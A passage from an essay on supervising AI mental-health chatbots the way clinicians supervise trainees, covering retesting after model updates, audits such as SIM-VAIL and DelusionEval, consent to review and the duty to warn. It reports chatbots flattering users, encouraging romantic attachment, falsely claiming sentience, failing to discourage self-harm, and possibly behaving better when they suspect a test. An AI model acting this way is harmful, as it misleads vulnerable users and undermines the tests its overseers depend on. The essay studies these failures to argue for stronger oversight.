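| Psychoeducation, such as explaining what a panic attack is | 300 conversations (1%) | 1,000 conversations (0.3%) |
| Practising a skill that a clinician has assigned | 300 conversations (1%) | 3,000 conversations (0.1%) |
| Open-ended emotional support | 1,000 conversations (0.3%) | 10,000 conversations (0.03%), with users doing as well as before |
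| Suicide-risk conversations | 3,000 simulated conversations and 300 real ones, with a clinician on call | Not available: a clinician joins or promptly reads every conversation |

Users do not keep to one task, a difficulty that prescription renewals mostly avoid. Someone may ask what a panic attack is and, four messages later, say that she can't go on. The system can be trusted to explain panic attacks without supervision only if it recognises when the conversation has moved beyond that task. So it would have to pass a test of detecting danger and calling in a person before it gained any autonomy, even on the easiest task.

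Real conversations about suicide are rare, so a small service would need months to collect enough of them. In the random sample of 600 conversations from the therapy chatbot Ash, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, a service would need about 30,000 conversations to obtain 300 such cases. A company with a million conversations a month would have enough within a day, but a small service with 5,000 a month would wait six months. It could use simulated conversations in the meantime, though they would not include everything that real users say.

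Requiring an unbroken run is strict, because even a system that makes one serious error in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one in a run of 3,000. Reviewers could allow one error if they read about 4,750 conversations, which would set the same upper limit. They should also find out why the error happened, since one user's unusual phrasing is less worrying than a fault that would affect every teenager.

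### Losing autonomy and testing again

If the system makes a serious error on a task after promotion, clinicians should go back to reviewing every conversation involving that task until the company has found the cause and the repaired system has passed again. Tasks that don't share the fault could continue, much as Utah proposed to remove flecainide without stopping the whole pilot. Clinicians should also increase review if their ratings stop matching the screening model's, or if complaints rise. If nobody is on duty to answer the system's calls for help, it should stop taking on tasks that depend on being able to make them.

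New kinds of users would also require closer review. A chatbot that has earned trust with adults would start with less autonomy with 14-year-olds, like the obstetrics trainee who moves to a more demanding hospital.

The bigger problem is that a company can replace an AI trainee overnight. A new model, new instructions or a change to the chatbot's memory may alter how it responds, even though users see the same name and screen. TechTarget reports Mello's concern that companies could significantly change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The agreement allows regular updates, but nothing in its three phases restarts the patient count after each one. Doctors could therefore review 250 patients without checking 250 decisions by the version that enters phase two.

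On the illustrative ladder, any such change would end the existing permission. The company would first run the new version on a stored set of difficult conversations, including all those that earlier versions got wrong. Every task that had reached sampling would then go back to post-send review until the new version qualified for sampling again. For the first three tasks, clinicians would need to read 14,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,330 hours, or about 19 people reading 30 hours a week for four weeks.

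A company that changed its model every month would rarely get past full review. It could instead keep the counselling version fixed for a year, except for urgent safety repairs, while it updated its other products. Clinicians would still have to check those repairs, because a change that helps a chatbot notice one kind of danger may make it miss another.

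## Where does the comparison between an AI system and a trainee fail?

A ladder of autonomy is based on the assumption that an AI system is enough like a trainee for clinicians to supervise it similarly. Williams and colleagues make the strongest case for that assumption. They want AI developers to copy three things that help make human therapists safe: a professional code of ethics, training that instils it, and supervision by somebody outside the therapy who can notice problems and act on them.

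Most chatbot safeguards resemble content moderation, in which software checks a message and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Williams and colleagues argue that this misses harms that don't appear in any single message. Over weeks and months, a chatbot could make users dependent on it, help them avoid what they fear, or echo a distorted belief until they are certain of it. They therefore want oversight to be "closer to clinical supervision than to content moderation", and to follow users from one conversation to the next.

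People who compare an AI model to a trainee are right about what content moderation misses, but the two differ in ways that affect what a supervisor can achieve.

### One correction for everybody

If a supervisor tells a trainee that she changes the subject whenever a client mentions death, the trainee can do better with her next client that afternoon. A deployed model does not improve this way. A user may get it to respond differently within a conversation, and some chatbots store notes about each user, but the underlying model stays the same until its developer changes it. A clinician who reads transcripts but has no influence over the developer can help individual users without ever correcting the fault in the model.

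"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for changes in a model's behaviour during deployment, though Williams and colleagues use it for both models and therapists. A therapist drifts from a treatment protocol gradually, through habit or tiredness. A model's parameters do not change between updates, so if its behaviour changes, it is probably because the developer has altered something, conversations have become longer or different people are using it. Reviewers therefore need a log of every update as well as the transcripts.

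When a developer changes an AI system, the fix or mistake reaches every user at once. Grow Therapy's change to its coach's memory reduced sycophancy for all clients, whereas a clinic with 500 therapists who flattered their clients would have to retrain them one by one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mistake of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

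The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. A training clinic would make a similar mistake if it passed a student because her clients liked her, despite her supervisors' doubts.

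OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem. It gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed, but if only one user in 1,000 asked about a serious personal decision during those few days, a model that was too eager to agree advised half a million people, more than a trainee could advise in a lifetime.

### Shared blind spots

Different therapists have different faults, which gives clients as a group some protection. Suppose a service has 1,000 therapists with 50 clients each, and 1% of the therapists never ask about suicide. Then 500 of the 50,000 clients have a therapist with this fault. If a single model counsels all 50,000 and has a 1% chance of the same fault, the expected number is still 500, but the fault affects either everybody or nobody. A client can also leave a therapist who isn't helping and find one who works differently, whereas a user who starts a new conversation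 with the same chatbot gets the same model.

Switching to another company's chatbot may not help either. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that language models tend to produce replies that suit a typical reader but can harm someone who interprets the world in an unusual way. In their example, a user writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Calling the police or going into hiding would be sensible advice for most people, but it could confirm a delusion if the user has paranoid schizophrenia. A therapist who had known him for months would be much more likely to tell the difference than a model that sees only his message.

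Garcia and colleagues believe that all language models have this weakness to some degree, and that further training can reduce but not remove it. They propose certifying chatbots for particular settings in reversible stages, which is similar to entrustment.

Sycophancy is also common across companies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A second opinion from another company's chatbot may therefore be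 just as flattering as the first.

Still, some models behave better than others. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine with SIM-VAIL, a system in which one AI plays a vulnerable client and another scores the chatbot's replies. On a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest score. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a service could draw its replies from several models. This would restore some of the variety found in a staff of therapists, but clinicians would have more systems to test.

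Shared faults are at least easier to find. A therapist's blind spot appears only in her own sessions, and her supervisor may hear very few of those. A model's blind spot can appear in any user's conversation, so reviewers who read a random sample learn something about the counsellor that every user talks to.

### A different counsellor under the same name

A trainee who handled suicidal clients well in March will probably do so in April, but an update can make a chatbot's record out of date. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Retesting after an update therefore has to cover the combined version.

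Newer models are often safer, but not always. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model a real history up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. An AI judge then checked the reply for particular behaviours, including delusional ones such as endorsing an implausible belief or claiming to be conscious. Three of OpenAI's models, from oldest to newest, compare as follows:

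| Model | Delusional behaviour | Sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |

A counselling service that replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o would have made both delusional behaviour and sycophancy worse. Moving on to GPT-5.4 would have cut delusional behaviour by more than two-thirds, but would only have returned sycophancy to its GPT-4 Turbo level. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

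A larger model is not necessarily safer. Among Anthropic's models, replies that encouraged a romantic or personal bond made up 13.6% of those from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% of those from the larger Claude Opus 4.7. In the SIM-VAIL tests, newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. This trend is encouraging, but a clinic cannot use it to predict whether next month's version will be better for its own clients.

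### Harm that builds up

A supervisor follows a trainee and her cases for months. Even with an hour a week and an incomplete account, the supervisor may notice that a client who used to talk about friends now mentions nobody except the trainee. Most screening models score one message or one conversation at a time, so they could miss a user going from 20 minutes a week with a chatbot in January to three hours a night in April if every conversation is kind, sensible and well within the rules.

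The most serious reports of gradual harm concern delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, has documented almost 300 cases in which long interactions with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish beliefs. It adds that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. These reports can't show how common the problem is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

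In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the chatbot logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages from users and chatbots, or about 20,600 per user, and the median conversation was 14 messages long. A reviewer who read one conversation of that length would see less than 0.1% of the messages in an average user's logs.

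Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk for longer and declare their love. The researchers chose participants who had come to harm, so we can infer little about ordinary users from the logs.

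The *DelusionEval* tests give more direct evidence that a long history can make a model's replies worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the histories, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only some of the conversations had that much history, so differences between conversations may explain part of the increase. Even so, a company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations will probably overestimate its safety.

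SIM-VAIL tested whether risk also builds up within shorter conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each simulated client one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 simulated clients talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations continued, most quickly with clients who had mania or psychosis. Risk was highest when ordinary supportive behaviour could reinforce the client's problem. For example, encouragement can help a depressed client get out of bed, but it may harm a manic client who has a business plan.

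Williams and colleagues call SIM-VAIL a promising step towards detecting harm across multiple conversations. But none of its conversations lasted more than ten turns, so it shows how risk grows within a conversation but not over weeks. SIM-VAIL also used an AI client instructed to provoke failures, so its results do not show how often real users encounter them.

Sycophancy could do gradual harm if people keep returning to an adviser that distorts their judgement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight turns. The AI took the side of roughly half of them. These participants were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again.

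The other participants talked to an AI that disapproved of what they had done, and no group talked to a neutral one. Some of the difference may therefore come from being challenged rather than flattered. The experiment also covered only one conversation, so it gives a reason to expect harm to accumulate but doesn't show that it does.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction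 is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory.

The study's design makes the result more relevant to supervision than its size suggests. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the AI started afresh each time and the change took place in the users. A reviewer who compared the AI's messages from the first and third weeks might have found no difference. To detect the change, the reviewer would have had to ask the users how their lives were going.

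In a British experiment, people became more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of a language model to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Each of 2,028 adults talked briefly with one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points.

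Participants felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings. Kirk and colleagues also compared regular users with 1,506 people who had just one conversation, and found that a month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

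A company that relies on users' ratings after each conversation would not learn about this kind of attachment. In its first statement on the April 2025 update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Other studies have found mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), active users became more attached to AI but did not report significantly more dependency overall. The heaviest users among them did report more withdrawal-related dependency.

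Together, the experiments suggest that a few weeks of use do little harm to the average adult. But they were too short, and their participants too typical, to show how a year of nightly conversations affects people who are isolated or prone to psychosis, the users a supervisor would most want to follow.

Some oversight already extends beyond a single conversation. OpenAI keeps temporary notes on earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but these notes are not designed to record that a user has stopped seeing friends. Grow Therapy lets clients' own therapists follow the conversations, which is closer to what Williams and colleagues want.

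A company without therapists could compare each user's recent weeks with their first few, looking at hours of use, the share of conversations held at night and how often the user mentions other people. These signals are crude, since someone whose husband has just died may have good reasons to talk more, and at night. A clinician would need to read the conversations before anyone acted on the numbers.

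### Asking a chatbot why

A supervisor who hears an odd remark on a recording can ask the trainee what she was thinking. The trainee's answer may be incomplete, as the research on nondisclosure shows, but she remembers some of what she was thinking. If a reviewer asks a chatbot why it gave a reply, the model generates new text based on the transcript. That explanation may sound reasonable without describing the process that produced the reply.

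The chat logs are another reason to be cautious about what chatbots say about themselves. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and that every participant received messages misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience or abilities. Falsely claiming to have feelings is different from falsely explaining a reply, but the misrepresentations were frequent enough that a reviewer should want better evidence than a chatbot's own account of why it replied as it did.

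Researchers can return a chatbot to an earlier moment in a conversation and change what the client said, which a supervisor cannot do with a trainee. In each SIM-VAIL conversation that went wrong, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They rewrote the client's preceding message in a calmer form and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning, so the original ones had depended partly on how the client worded that one message.

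The researchers also replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower than in the unaltered conversations. This modest improvement suggests that stepping in early also improves later replies.

### Replays and rehearsals

Developers of AI counselling systems have some useful tools that supervisors of human therapists lack. With complete transcripts, developers can test a repaired model on the conversations that went wrong before releasing it to users.

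Replays can mislead, though. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly. The chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies, about two-thirds of which came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so conversations selected for their bad replies will tend to look better the second time. A company that tested a repair on its worst transcripts could mistake this improvement for an effect of the repair. It should also rerun the old version on those transcripts and compare the repaired version with that rerun.

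A replay also cannot show how the user would have answered a better reply. In *DelusionEval*, each new message came from the original transcript, regardless of what the tested model had just written. The scores therefore could not reflect whether gently questioning a delusion would have improved the rest of the conversation or led the user to get angry and leave.

Developers can test a chatbot with simulated clients that respond to what it writes. This lets them see how it handles dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, whereas every therapist must at some point see her first suicidal client. Scult and colleagues explain that Grow Therapy's psychologists base their test cases on patterns in real conversations and try several variations of each. Before launch, licensed therapists also tested the company's AI coach, and then a pilot group of clients used it.

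These simulations can be fairly realistic. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges from SIM-VAIL and thought 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. But Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clients are less varied than real patients. They also tested the models directly rather than the finished products, which may add their own instructions, filters and memory.

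The score also depends on which AI plays the client and judges the replies. In the main tests, Anthropic's models did both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main tests. A company should therefore use more than one simulator before concluding that its chatbot is almost free of faults.

Finally, recent models often show signs of treating conversations as possible tests. If they behave better when they do, good test results are weaker evidence of how they will treat real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit, but all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model could treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Developers can check for a difference in behaviour by comparing the faults clinicians find in simulated conversations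 with those in a random sample of real ones. If a fault is much more common with real users, the simulations do not show how often it occurs in practice.

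## Who consents to the oversight, and who answers for harm?

Clinicians have to read what users wrote to find faults in real conversations, and sometimes users wrote about things they had told nobody else. A human trainee's clients agree to this before therapy starts and know who is responsible for it. Most people who turn to a general-purpose chatbot have agreed only to a company's terms of service.

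### What a trainee's client agrees to

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires trainees to tell clients that they are in training and under supervision, and to give the supervisor's name, when the supervisor is legally responsible for the treatment. Psychologists also need permission before they record a session, and they normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. A client who doesn't want a stranger to hear the session can refuse the recording or look for a qualified therapist, though they may not be able to afford one.

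The supervisor's name matters because the supervisor answers for the trainee's work. A court can hold supervisors liable for a trainee's negligence, since the trainee works under their authority. It can also hold them liable for their own negligence, for example if they assigned a client the trainee was not ready for. In return, supervisors have power over the case and can see the client themselves or move the client to someone more experienced.

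| | Trainee | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How the client agrees to review | Gives permission before a recording | Accepts the terms of service |
| Who reviews | A named senior clinician | Unnamed staff trained in the company's rules |
| Who can take over | The supervisor | Usually nobody |
| Who answers for harm | The trainee, the supervisor and often the clinic | Courts are still deciding |

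Some companies have told users more about who may read their conversations. In its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini chatbot, Google warned people not to enter confidential information they would not want a human reviewer to see. Woebot repeatedly told users that it was not a crisis service and that no human would be reading their messages in real time, as its founder explains in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication. That warning was useful because someone who thinks a nurse is watching may wait for help that isn't coming. But staff did read some transcripts afterwards, and a user could easily have missed that "in real time" left room for this.

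To get proper consent, a service would have to tell users who may read their conversations, how soon, and what would make a reviewer contact someone else. It should tell them in the chat, before they disclose anything.

### The duty to protect

Therapists promise confidentiality with exceptions, and the best-known exception comes from a case in which a senior clinician overruled a junior colleague. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he meant to kill a young woman. Poddar did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Moore's superior then ordered no further action and had Moore's letter and notes destroyed. Two months later Poddar killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

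In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. Many American states have since adopted some version of this duty, often limited to serious threats against an identifiable victim. Others allow therapists to warn but don't require it. Therapists may also break confidentiality to protect a suicidal client.

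OpenAI argues, in its defence against lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). There are good reasons to distinguish a chatbot company from a therapist. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant by a remark and usually knows his name and address, while the company may have little more than text that could be fiction.

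Scale is another problem. Suppose that one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users is planning an attack, and that the company's reviewers recognise 90% of those 500 people. If they also wrongly judge one in 100,000 of the other users to be dangerous, they will report 5,000 harmless people to the police along with 450 real attackers. These rates are invented, but any company would face the same difficulty with such a rare danger. Futurism also raises the possibility that somebody could impersonate an enemy and type threats to get armed police sent to the enemy's home.

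These arguments support a high threshold and careful review. They are weaker as arguments against any duty at all, because once a company's trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that an attack is likely, the company knows something the potential victims do not.

### When OpenAI tells somebody

OpenAI already has a procedure that resembles a therapist's duty to protect, although it set the terms itself. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations for trained staff to read in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

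| What reviewers find | Who hears about it |
|---|---|
| An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |
| Possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent may, but without access to the conversation |
| An adult at risk of suicide | Nobody outside the conversation, though ChatGPT suggests crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, emergency help |

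The last row combines two statements. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The April 2026 policy describes police referrals only for harm to others. It also announced a forthcoming feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. This is closer to a therapist agreeing with a client whom to call in a crisis, and the user consents in advance.

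OpenAI's wording on violence became firmer between the two statements. In 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, and in 2026 it wrote that it does notify them. The later policy also takes into account that some users never state a target, method or time. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, happened between the two statements.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself. Six of the victims were killed at the local secondary school. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it.

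OpenAI's reasons for not alerting the police are in dispute. The lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) allege that a safety team recommended referring the conversations to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this to protect OpenAI's reputation. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame the global affairs team led by Chris Lehane. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. No court has ruled on the claims. The chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the community that he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

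Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has been asking the court to dismiss the cases since September. Bot Mutiny summarises the fuller arguments that emerged in December. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs argue that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent content, which OpenAI disputes.

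Those figures show that the chatbot often recognised a problem, but not whether a person should have acted on it. A therapist whose patient needed 500 reminders to seek help would be expected to do more than repeat the advice. But we know about this decision because of what happened eight months later. OpenAI has presumably banned other people who wrote about violence and never hurt anybody, and judging its threshold fairly would mean examining those cases too.

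The ban may also have made Van Rootselaar harder to monitor. She opened a second account, so the ban did not keep her off the service. A clinic that discharged a threatening patient would still have to consider the people at risk, and a company that bans someone for planning violence should decide at the same time whether to notify the police.

In a similar lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI staff had reviewed the account. If courts impose a duty only on companies that have read a conversation, a company could reduce its legal risk by reading less. A duty like Tarasoff's, which also covers what a therapist should have recognised, would give companies less reason to avoid reading conversations.

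Woebot had one safeguard against the conflict of interest that the plaintiffs allege, a committee that assessed safety events. Its members were Woebot's chief clinical officer, another executive and a paid outside physician, who chaired it. Serious events had to be reported within 24 hours. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, warns that oversight this expensive may encourage companies to operate as if they were unregulated.

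### Who else can read the conversations?

The litigation has also tested how private a chatbot conversation is. The Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* made conversations with a licensed psychotherapist privileged in American federal courts, with some exceptions, but no equivalent privilege protects what people tell ChatGPT.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the passages from Van Rootselaar's conversations in the court papers fully sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, a federal law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found none of these sufficient and allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and references to other people. She has not yet decided whether to release the complete logs.

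Few people will object to publishing a mass killer's messages, and the province wanted them public. But a user in a custody dispute could also find his conversations with a chatbot used as evidence. A therapist would explain the limits of confidentiality in the first session, and a chatbot offering emotional support should do the same.

### Do people say less when they are watched?

Some evidence suggests that people are less open when they think a person is listening. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer. Participants who believed it was automatic were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person was operating it. They also tried less hard to make a good impression and showed sadness more openly. The more guarded participants thought someone was listening at the time, so a reviewer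 who might read the transcript later could have a smaller effect.

People may worry more about the consequences of disclosure than about being overheard. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or under their control. These clients already had a confidential relationship with a professional, so people might disclose even less to a chatbot that could send police to their home.

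The bug-in-the-eye trial is more reassuring, since live supervision did not seem to harm patients' relationship with their therapist. But the patients had agreed to it, the comparison group's sessions were also on video, and the trial excluded suicidal people, who have the most reason to fear being watched.

The argument for monitoring conversations is that reviewers find emergencies. In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns among 106 users. Clinicians who read conversations with the chatbot Ash found three in which it had failed to offer help to somebody who mentioned self-harm. These studies show that some users are in danger and that a chatbot can miss it, but neither shows that reviewers prevented a death, because nobody knows what would have happened to these people otherwise.

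On balance, this evidence supports review with limited and predictable consequences. A service could promise suicidal adults that they will hear first from a clinician, then from a contact they have chosen, and that it will call the emergency services only if their life seems to be in immediate danger. It could also measure how much review discourages honesty by randomly assigning new users to different forms of review, describing each one truthfully and comparing how often people mention suicidal thoughts. If people in one group disclosed much less, the extra safety from reviewing their conversations might not make up for what they left unsaid.

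### The people who read

Screening saves reviewers time, but it makes more of what they read distressing. In the earlier example of a million conversations a month, 14 people reading for 30 hours a week would get through the 10,089 flagged conversations in four weeks. Each would read about 720, or six an hour. The chatbot would have done nothing wrong in most of these conversations, but many would still contain suicidal thoughts, abuse or psychosis, because the model screens for them.

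A therapist hears such things too, but over months she also sees some clients recover. A reviewer usually reads one conversation and never learns what happened next. Social media moderators do comparable work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. They had watched graphic videos as well as read text, so the settlement is an imperfect guide to the risk of reading transcripts.

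Clinical supervision already includes support for the person doing the work, and reviewers need it for the same reasons. The Australian crisis line study suggests that some staff will not ask for support, so it should be part of the schedule. A service could also mix flagged conversations with random ones and limit how many hours anyone spends on suicide cases. This would slow the reading, and the company would have to hire more reviewers.

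### What state laws require

American states disagree about whether AI may offer therapy. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that governors in 22 states had signed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) note in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* that some of this year's laws restrict AI in therapy or require clinicians to disclose their use of AI and get patients' consent.

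Illinois enacted its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Nevada and Utah also passed laws that year, which the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board has summarised. Vermont followed in June 2026.

| State | What AI may do | What a licensed professional must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Help professionals with administration and tasks such as notes, but not hold therapeutic conversations | Take full responsibility for the output, approve any treatment plan it drafts, and get written consent before using it on recorded sessions |
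| Nevada | Administrative work for human providers, but no mental health care | Independently review whatever it produces |
| Utah | Talk to users about their mental health, if it discloses that it is an AI | Nothing for each reply |
| Vermont | Write mental health advice | Check the advice before it reaches the patient |

Violations can cost up to $10,000 each in Illinois and up to $15,000 in Nevada. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, also bans companies from selling or sharing users' data and restricts advertising. It gives legal protection to companies that develop mental health chatbots responsibly, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*.

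Illinois is stricter with AI than with trainees. A trainee may talk to clients alone under supervision, but a chatbot such as Therabot apparently could not provide therapy there even if a clinician read every message afterwards. This protects people from untested products that claim to be therapists. However, the laws in Illinois and Nevada mainly target services that provide or advertise mental health care, and people can use a general-purpose chatbot for therapy even if it isn't presented as a therapist. The bans may therefore keep clinically supervised products off the market while people continue to confide in unsupervised ones.

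Other laws cover companion apps regardless of what they claim to treat. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. The state can learn little about safety from the number of referrals unless it also learns how many users in danger were not referred.

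Australia's medicines regulator takes a broader approach. Williams and colleagues explain that it holds that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device when used for a medical purpose. Developers must either stop people from using such a product for health support or show that it is safe for that use.

In its 2025 ethical guidance, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to tell patients when they use AI, obtain informed consent and remain responsible for the final decisions. That November, it also issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified professional. Because patients do so anyway, the association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians on how to raise the subject. Asking takes little effort, but the clinician then hears only the patient's version of the chatbot conversation. If the patient is willing to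 share the transcript, the clinician can review it as a supervisor would.

### Utah's draft of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office published draft legislation for the 2027 session called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". It has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone". It would go much further than the state's chatbot law in defining what counts as human oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes its main provisions, which divide clinical AI into three classes:

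| Class | What it does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that covers Doctronic's prescription renewals. Such an agreement can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation, but under the draft it could not waive liability for malpractice.

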